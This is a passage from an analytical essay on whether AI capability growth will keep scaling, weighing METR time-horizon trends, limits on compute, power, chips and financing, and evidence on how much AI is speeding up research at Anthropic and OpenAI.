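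Neither forecast has held up well against later models. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the simple curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, already public when the paper appeared, was 4 hours 53 minutes, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that same month was about 12 hours. The two-part model did better, but only because it predicted growth for longer. If it followed the old seven-month trend until July 2026, it would have allowed for a horizon of about seven hours by then, which Opus 4.6 had passed in February. The plateau it predicted after July had not appeared by November.

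Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They did not claim to have disproved the growth itself, and they wrote that new breakthroughs could sustain it. That idea is still consistent with the failed forecast, since anyone can add another sigmoid for each new method, but it then no longer predicts when growth will slow.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR warns that its horizons do not measure everything AI can do. A two-hour task is one a capable newcomer could finish in two hours, and an experienced employee who knows the code may need far less time. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic checks. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.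 When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

METR's *Notes* lists a finding that project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real open-source software. If that fraction were the same for every model and task length, the horizons would be lower but the doubling time would not change. If the fraction is higher on longer tasks, the measured growth rate is also too high.

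In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is widening between horizons extrapolated from ECI scores and the figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. By his reconstruction, the best model on 1 September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

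Part of that difference comes from comparing the best model from any company with particular companies' results. When Naam matches the models, the factors fall to 33 and 41. His benchmark figure is also an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and he discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. But even a factor of 33 is hard to explain entirely by such choices. A model that finishes a week-long programming exercise may still fail at a short job that depends on knowing what a colleague wanted.

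METR's November update found a similar split, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results show a weakness in late 2026, but not how quickly it is shrinking, because there is no long record of earlier models on the same tasks.

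### Scales without fixed units

Time horizons probably don't measure amounts of ability. METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed about three months later. If minutes were amounts of ability, this 426-minute gain would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe of a minor version update.

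Taking the logarithm of the horizon removes the absurdity, but it also turns the exponential into a straight line. The logged horizon closely tracks the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, which rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. Saying that the horizon doubles every few months is therefore nearly the same as saying that the share of tasks completed rises by a few percentage points every few months. The exponential may even reflect how long people take to do tasks more than how AI improves. METR's own engineers did tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the outsiders it hired, but few would call the outsiders one-tenth as capable. If human working time rises exponentially with difficulty, steady gains in ability will produce exponential gains in the horizon.

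The ECI doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans, but it has to assume a curve linking ability to benchmark scores. On the usual curve, moving from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as moving from 73% to 88%. Other curves fit comparably well and would give different gaps between models.

This problem could also affect the acceleration measured in 2024. METR's test combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and measured progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the short ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, constant progress would look like a speed-up. The ECI has a similar change in content, because many newer benchmarks test the multi-step reasoning that newer models are trained to do. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark and shows no speed-up, which is as consistent with this explanation as with Epoch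 AI's.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere, so going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not challenge the exponential trend. When they estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results almost matched METR's. They caution that difficulty may also rise unevenly among longer tasks, which matters now that METR's chart extends to a working week.

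Capability can also be measured in money. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. It tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimates that each 1% gain costs about $2,500 of human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no improvements that held up on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, made real improvements, with horizons of up to about $3,000. On this measure, AI went from useless to modestly useful in about a year. Because it started from zero, the gain cannot be described as tenfold or linear.

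### Claims that hold on any scale

Rescaling the vertical axis of a capability graph doesn't change the order of the models or their dates. A claim about speed is therefore safest when it names a task and says when AI could do it. In August 2025, the best public models had a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that took a person a little over two hours. By November 2026, they could finish tasks that took about a week. Both statements hold whether the underlying ability doubled, rose by a few points, or has no meaningful size.

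The claims that capability grows exponentially and that it grows only linearly both lack this protection. The claim that progress sped up in 2024 is partly protected. It depends on treating the steps before and after the speed-up as comparable, but the speed-up appears on several scales, and the faster time-horizon trend has lasted into late 2026. The evidence for the speed-up is stronger for work that a computer can check than for work that needs judgement.

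The second premise is weaker than most of these claims. It requires only that models keep gaining abilities as inputs grow, whatever the shape of the curve, and they have done so on almost every measure. An argument for danger based on it still has to name the abilities that matter and show that models are approaching them, because a week-long horizon on programming tasks does not by itself show how well a model can deceive people or run an organisation.

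## How far the growth can be extended

Premise 3 of the scaling reply requires dangerous systems to arrive while compute and capability are still growing fast, so anyone who makes the reply has to extend the curves past the last measurement. Thorstad warns against this with the example of world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the population record and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

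The formula for world population divides about 180 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. Its forecasts stayed within about 15% of the true population for forty years. For 2000 it gives 6.7 billion people, when the true figure was a little over 6 billion. By 2023 the forecast was useless, because the formula gives more than 50 billion and the true figure was 8.06 billion.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with modern data. A hyperbola fits the years from 1700 to 2000, and a slower curve fits the eleven thousand years before that. He attributes the change around 1700 to industrialisation and fossil fuels. Since 2000 the population has fallen below the hyperbola, and he expects it to peak at about 8.2 billion in 2030. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off near 11 billion around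 2100, so the two forecasts differ by almost three billion people even though growth has already slowed.

A good exponential fit tells us little about when growth will slow, because an S-curve stays close to the exponential that matches its early part until it nears its ceiling. The S-curve is 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below at 10%. The exponential is not twice as high until the S-curve reaches half its ceiling. METR's time horizons can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so growth could get about halfway to a ceiling before the data revealed it. With an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, an S-curve goes from 1% to 50% of its ceiling in about two years. An excellent exponential fit up to November 2026 is therefore compatible with growth that flattens in 2028. A more definite forecast requires examining what produces the growth and what could stop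 it.

### What could slow the growth of compute

Epoch AI's 2024 *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed set by unavoidable delays in the computation. The largest training runs were then growing about fourfold a year. The analysts concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reports that this would be a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 and that power and chips are the biggest obstacles.

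The 10,000-fold increase is measured from a model released in 2023, so part of it has already happened. The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves only a 400-fold increase to reach the 2030 figure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts the full 10,000-fold increase as future growth in its moderate scenario. If growth is measured from Grok 4 instead, with the paper's rule for efficiency gains unchanged, effective training compute would rise about 32,000-fold before reaching the limit, far short of the scenario's ten million-fold.

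**Electric power.** In spring 2026 the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and had cost about $35 billion. According to Epoch AI, if power needs keep doubling every year, as in the longer-run trend, a single supercomputer would draw 9 gigawatts in 2030 and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Recent growth has been faster, with the single-site power record doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difficulty of finding 9 gigawatts in one place is not a hard limit, because companies can spread a training run over several sites, though so far they have done this only at smaller scales.

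**Construction time.** At fourfold growth a year, compute rises tenfold every 20 months. If a site takes three years to build, a company has to order the next one, and perhaps the one after, before it knows whether the current one is profitable. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated one to three years for very large sites and gave Meta's Hyperion, expected in late 2029 or 2030, as a slow case. Builders have since been faster. By November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) was reporting that gigawatt sites can take two years or less, and its June 2026 dataset projects that Hyperion will be operating in January 2028.

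Construction is now causing a pause in the growth of the largest AI data centres. Analysts measure data-centre capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The capacity of the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year from August 2024, and Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. It expected no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend. The return would be only partial, since Hyperion, at 3.7 million, would be about 30% below the fitted trend line, and growth between mid-2026 and January 2028 would average about 2.2-fold a year.

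Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, their share goes from 20% to about 80% in five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach that share in three years. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production, so their growth would slow sometime between 2029 and 2031.

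Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, fourfold annual growth would require total investment to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of present world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then.

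Borrowing can postpone that problem. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips, and Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the company leasing them defaults.

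The article concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports limiting that claim to the near term. The guarantors sell into the same boom, so a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both the borrowers and the firms backing them. Executives of three companies that rent out AI chips discussed the same issue at an event held by The Information, whose account treats capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. The best argument that financing can continue is revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Its compute bill is also growing. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

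Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute, so a run with 400 times the compute needs about 20 times the text. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2029. Developers can respond by training on the same text more than once, generating synthetic data, or putting more of the compute into reinforcement learning. A shortage of text would therefore reduce the return on compute but would not stop compute from growing.

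| Limit | State in 2026 | When it would slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Largest site about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Mid-2026 to late 2027, then a partial recovery |
| Money | About $1 trillion a year of AI investment | 2028 to 2029, unless revenue keeps multiplying |
| Natural text | Scarce, with substitutes of uncertain quality | About 2029 |
| Chips | New capacity up 2.5x a year, leading developers up about 4x | 2029 to 2031 |
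| Electric power | Largest sites a little over 1 gigawatt | About 2030 |

Most of the public numbers come from Epoch AI, which has to infer many of them from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its broader report, *AI in 2030*, concluded that growth in every key input could continue to 2030. It named investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend. Under the 2026 estimates, fast growth could still continue for several more years, but it would continue into the 2030s only if AI transformed the economy first.

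None of these limits would stop the growth of compute outright. If annual spending stopped growing after several years in which new capacity grew 2.5-fold annually, and chips kept improving by 30% a year per dollar, the total stock would still grow by almost 80% in the first year and nearly 60% in the second. This is because each year's chips add to those already installed.

### What a slowdown would do to capability

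Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect the trend in METR's time horizon chart. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's research compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. Under those assumptions, the two growth rates must be proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would too.

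Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in size. Under the theory, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not regard the test as decisive.

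One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. It has AI models reaching a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The forecast excludes a software feedback loop because it treats experiments as the only input to better algorithms and gives no role to extra researchers, human or artificial. It is therefore a good model of progress from scaling alone, without self-improvement.

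The forecast's dates already look too late. In METR's November 2026 update, the best models finish week-long programming tasks. A working month is about four times as long, so reaching it takes two more doublings. That would happen in mid-2027 at the current pace, or in early 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The assumption of proportionality also looks weaker, because the horizon now grows about tenfold a year while compute grows three- to fivefold, about as fast as before. Something other than compute has sped up the horizon's growth, and the forecast depends on whether that will last.

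### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

One possible explanation for the fast trend since 2024 is the growth of reinforcement learning, which used very little compute at first. If it starts at a thousandth of the compute used for pretraining and grows tenfold every four months, as it did between OpenAI's o1 and o3, it matches pretraining after a year. The next tenfold increase then requires total training compute to grow more than fivefold. If this explanation is right, the trend should slow toward its earlier pace once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, probably in 2026 or 2027.

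Ord gave the most detailed version of the argument in October 2025, when he compared the gains from different uses of compute. He estimated that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the traditional step from one GPT number to the next, brings roughly the same gain as a thousandfold increase in inference compute, which lets the finished model work on each answer for far longer. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models suggested to him that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching one step in the GPT series would therefore take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

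Ord estimated that developers had already made one such millionfold increase, which at most doubled the total cost of training because they started from almost nothing. A second would multiply the cost by about a million, which nobody can afford. Inference has a different drawback, since a company pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Ord has since argued that the running costs of AI agents are rising exponentially along with their time horizons, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. If he is right, part of the measured growth in capability comes from spending more per task.

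His exchange rates are averages over tests on which both weaker and stronger models can make some progress, and they do not hold for harder work. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levelled off at a horizon of around ten minutes however much text it could generate, while GPT-5 passed two hours. No affordable amount of extra inference would bring GPT-4o up to GPT-5's level. So training must have added abilities that longer answers do not supply, and an estimate based on how far inference can substitute for training will understate them.

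High running costs also tend to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A task that needs a thousand times the usual compute would become affordable in about three years at the slowest rate and about one year at the fastest. Falling prices answer the objection about cost better than the objection about progress, since each new frontier ability may still be extremely expensive at first.

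Ord's pessimism also relied on pretraining having stalled. OpenAI's loss figures, published in November 2026, show renewed improvement, and Raschka reads them as evidence that pretraining had fallen out of fashion rather than reached its limits. Larger pretraining runs give developers something else to spend on as the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out, though these runs are fully subject to the limits on money and chips.

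METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026, so the expected slowdown has not shown up in its data. The catch-up argument has not failed yet, because its proponents gave the slowdown until 2027 to appear and because AI's own contribution to research could be masking a fading catch-up effect. From the start of 2024 to November 2026, the horizon doubled about eight and a half times at four months per doubling, against about five times at the old pace. Models are therefore roughly two years ahead of the older trend, and would stay ahead even if growth returned to its earlier rate.

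### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast of a plateau dates from late 2024, when a number of people in the industry concluded that bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) described this as a recognition that scaling had "hit a wall". It cited GPT-4.5 as a modest improvement and said gains from longer answers had been smaller and confined to science, mathematics, logic and coding.

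That diagnosis was partly right. OpenAI's pretraining loss did improve slowly between 2023 and late 2025, and capability has risen fastest where a computer can check the answer. But the conclusion that general progress had lost momentum was wrong. GPT-5 appeared a month later, and within 16 months the best models were handling week-long tasks. Brookings also saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary technician. About a year later, AI was doing a substantial part of Anthropic's research.

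Brookings cites a survey in which most researchers doubted that scaling would produce general intelligence. They could still be right, but their view is harder to judge because they were not predicting a slowdown and there is no agreed test for general intelligence. Models have improved a great deal at long-term planning and reasoning, one of the weaknesses listed alongside the survey, but another, the inability to keep learning after training, remains.

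The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 performed worst, because a model already on sale had exceeded the curve's implied ceiling.

Proponents have a poor record over long periods. Besides Good and Yudkowsky, whose predicted dates have passed, Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Proponents' forecasts over a few years have been much better, and have mostly erred on the cautious side. METR's seven-month doubling time was too slow from 2024 on. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated from it that AI could automate many month-long tasks within three to six years, and for programming even three years now looks too long. *AI 2027* erred the other way. According to Brookings, its scenario had agents becoming great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, but in March 2026 real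 agents were still doing almost none of Anthropic's research without close supervision.

The compute forecast is the least settled. Growth of fourfold a year from GPT-4's release gives about 5 × 10^26 operations by mid-2025, which almost exactly matches Grok 4. In spring 2026, when the trend implied more than twice as much, Epoch AI still listed no larger run, though one may exist because companies publish little about their training. But if the ceiling in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* turns out to be irrelevant because developers found better uses for their chips than larger training runs, proponents will have been right about capability for reasons their compute forecasts left out.

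### How much further the trend has to run

The scaling reply includes no threshold for how capable a system must be to be dangerous, so how far the growth must continue depends on the milestone chosen. The table starts from the situation in November 2026 and gives the time needed to reach each milestone at the current doubling time and at the old one. The last row starts from 12 minutes, which Naam reports as OpenAI's central estimate for tasks inside the company at 80% reliability.

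| Milestone | Increase needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long programming tasks, 50% reliability | 4x (0.6 orders of magnitude) | 7 months | 14 months |
| Year-long programming tasks, 50% reliability | 50x (1.7 orders) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Year-long tasks inside a company, 80% reliability | 10,000x (4 orders) | 4 years | 7.8 years |

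Reaching the programming milestones requires a modest extension of the trend. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in March 2023. Horizons have grown by 2.8 orders of magnitude in the less than four years since, and year-long tasks need 1.7 more. Even at the old pace, models would reach that point in early 2030, about when the limits on chips, money and power are due to take effect.

For ordinary company work, the starting point is far lower, OpenAI's estimate has been growing more slowly than benchmark horizons, and at the old pace the milestone falls in 2034. A forecaster who thinks danger requires this kind of competence, such as running an organisation or managing people over many months, has to extend the curve well beyond the years in which compute can be expected to keep growing fourfold. The delays Whitfill and colleagues calculated would then apply.

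The singularity hypothesis requires more than any row of the table. Thorstad points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, the thousandfold increase that some defenders envisage would take twenty years. These defenders instead assume accelerating growth, which would have to last through ten doublings from the human level. Nobody has managed to construct a scale for measuring those doublings, so there is no measured trend to extend. The scaling reply can still hold if growth slows to the old pace, at least for programming, but a long slowdown would defeat the singularity hypothesis.

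Only the modest form of the reply has that advantage. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows by seven orders of magnitude in the decade after parity. That decade would run far into the 2030s, past every date at which the limits on compute are expected to bind. Defenders of the scenario need a reason to think growth would continue despite those limits, and the forty years for which von Foerster's projection held do not provide one.

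## Telling scaling apart from AI-driven AI research

The growth measured since 2019 supports the scaling reply only if money and human researchers produced it. If AI was already doing much of the research, the same growth would be evidence of a feedback loop, and Thorstad's objections to such loops would apply. The two explanations are easy to tell apart for the early years, when AI could do very little research, but hard to tell apart for 2026.

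### AI's contribution before 2026

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them about 20% faster.

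Tools that slowed the developers in the trial are unlikely to have sped up AI research much, because much of that research is also careful work on large bodies of code by people who know the code well. The comparison is imperfect, since maintaining open-source software isn't AI research and newcomers to a project might have gained more from the tools.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models did speed developers up, but the study's method was no longer reliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, so the raw data probably understated the speed-up. Many also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

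The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides evidence closer to AI research. In April 2026, METR sorted contributions to the contest by whether people or AI agents had made them. The most influential idea, a training method called Muon that developers have since adopted widely, came with the third record in 2024, before agents could do such work. The best agents of August 2025 still found no improvement that held up when METR retested it. This evidence is limited because agents may have seen published solutions during training, the list of records leaves out failed attempts, and a method that works on a model with 124 million parameters may fail on a far larger one.

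Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. As late as March 2026, AI was completing only 1% of the company's research and development with no more than high-level supervision. The scaling reply is therefore right about 2019 to 2025 if "no self-improvement" means that AI helped too little to change the pace of progress.

### How much AI helps researchers in 2026

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of people doing AI research. With an uplift of 2, a researcher does in one day what used to take two. AI progress speeds up by less than the uplift, because research also needs chips for experiments. If labour and experimental compute contributed equally, so that doubling either one raised the pace of progress by about 41%, a fourfold uplift would double the pace.

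Most of the published figures are not measurements of uplift at all, but of something related to it.

| Evidence | Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | 0.84 | Speed on real open-source tasks |
| METR's survey | about 2 | What people say about their own productivity |
| Mythos Preview system card | about 4 | What people say about their own productivity |
| Anthropic's merged code | 8 | Code accepted per contributor per day |
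| Kwa's inference | above 2 | Uplift calculated from the merged code |

A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. METR urges great caution about both self-reported figures, and the 2025 trial supports this, since the developers who took part were wrong even about whether AI had helped. METR (2026) separately reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The Mythos Preview card also reports a survey in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

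The eightfold rise in code is harder to dismiss, because a company can count code. Kwa, speaking for himself and not for METR, argues that it implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every result needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double their output of both, because each result would still need the same amount of other work. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that they were writing code they did not need or using code to replace some of the other work.

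The uplift then depends on how well code can replace the rest. In the simplest standard model, research output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of the share of time originally spent on coding. A share of one half gives an uplift of 2.8, one third gives 2, and one fifth gives 1.5. The model also assumes that the extra code is useful. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one person reports that faster coding lets their team test more product ideas, but good ones turn up about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with his assumptions.

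OpenAI's figures show the same gap between activity and progress. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures use by valuing the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Doubling every month for a year would multiply usage about 4,000-fold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that AI can now act as a research intern, carrying out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that people still set the priorities and judge the results, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures of activity.

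### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about 2026 comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

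The 80% is AI's share of the speed-up, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI's extra help supplies 0.8 of the increase. Without it, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace, so about 60% of its present progress has other causes. If the true pace is 3, AI's extra help accounts for slightly more than half of present progress, and if the true pace is 1.3, it accounts for less than a fifth. So even if the pace has doubled, most of Anthropic's progress may come from the causes that the scaling reply describes.

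The doubling depends on how one interprets scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Reasonable changes to the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the evaluators included models from every developer. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and no change in the rate of progress. The faster rate becomes visible when the unreleased models are included.

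In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a simpler explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Nobody attributed the 2024 speed-up to AI systems doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak.

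If nostalgebraist is right, the evidence from Anthropic supports the scaling reply. The timing favours this explanation, because the faster trend began months before AI did much research there without close supervision. The evaluators also thought that other factors had probably influenced the change in late 2025. But they had seen Anthropic's training compute broken down by type and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, a judgement that may rest on evidence outsiders cannot see.

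dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart as a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line. On this fit the later rate is 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. dprkay thinks that the doubling may be real but recent, with a rate nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. Hiring is another possible cause, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report named it as one of the biggest factors. Growing sales could pay for that hiring. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

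Anthropic expressed less certainty in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

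People who expected little help from AI have had to revise their views. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. But AI is still far from running the research. The evaluators found that it could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

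### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's pretraining loss changed pace more sharply than any capability score. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability a model typically assigns to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year in relative terms and now rises by about 17%.

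The exact ratio is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend make the recent decline between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one. The line for the recent decline is based on few models, because most of the 13 came out before the break. However, the fit excludes an unreleased model with a lower loss than any of the 13.

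AI-driven research is one possible cause. OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily by 2026, and a software feedback loop would produce better training methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which it calls the null hypothesis. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its researchers kept finding better methods in the meantime, but did not apply them to a large new model until one that OpenAI called Spud, around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more chips than its last big pretraining run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

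Several facts favour gw's account. The break came in February 2026, but models released then reflect earlier research, mostly from 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. Part of the improvement also only returned models to a level they had reached before. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

A rough calculation shows how much catching up OpenAI could have had to do. If effective compute for pretraining had grown 13-fold a year, the 2020 scaling law would have predicted that loss would fall by about 12% a year, or 0.11 from a starting point of 0.9. The actual fall was a fifth of that, so on this measure progress was unusually slow in the years before 2026. The new pace is about 1.4 times what the law predicts. Scaling laws that include a floor on loss predict smaller declines, which would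 leave more of the new pace unexplained.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had never stopped falling before. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If a backlog of human research caused OpenAI's break, a company that kept improving its pretraining should show a smaller one, and Anthropic does. If AI agents caused it, Anthropic's break should be about as sharp, since AI was writing most of its code by May. AI could still have caused Anthropic's smaller change.

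Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, bends when the loss curve does. According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason in a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, for instance by working through a problem at length. Both indices let models produce long answers, so gains in either ability raise the score.

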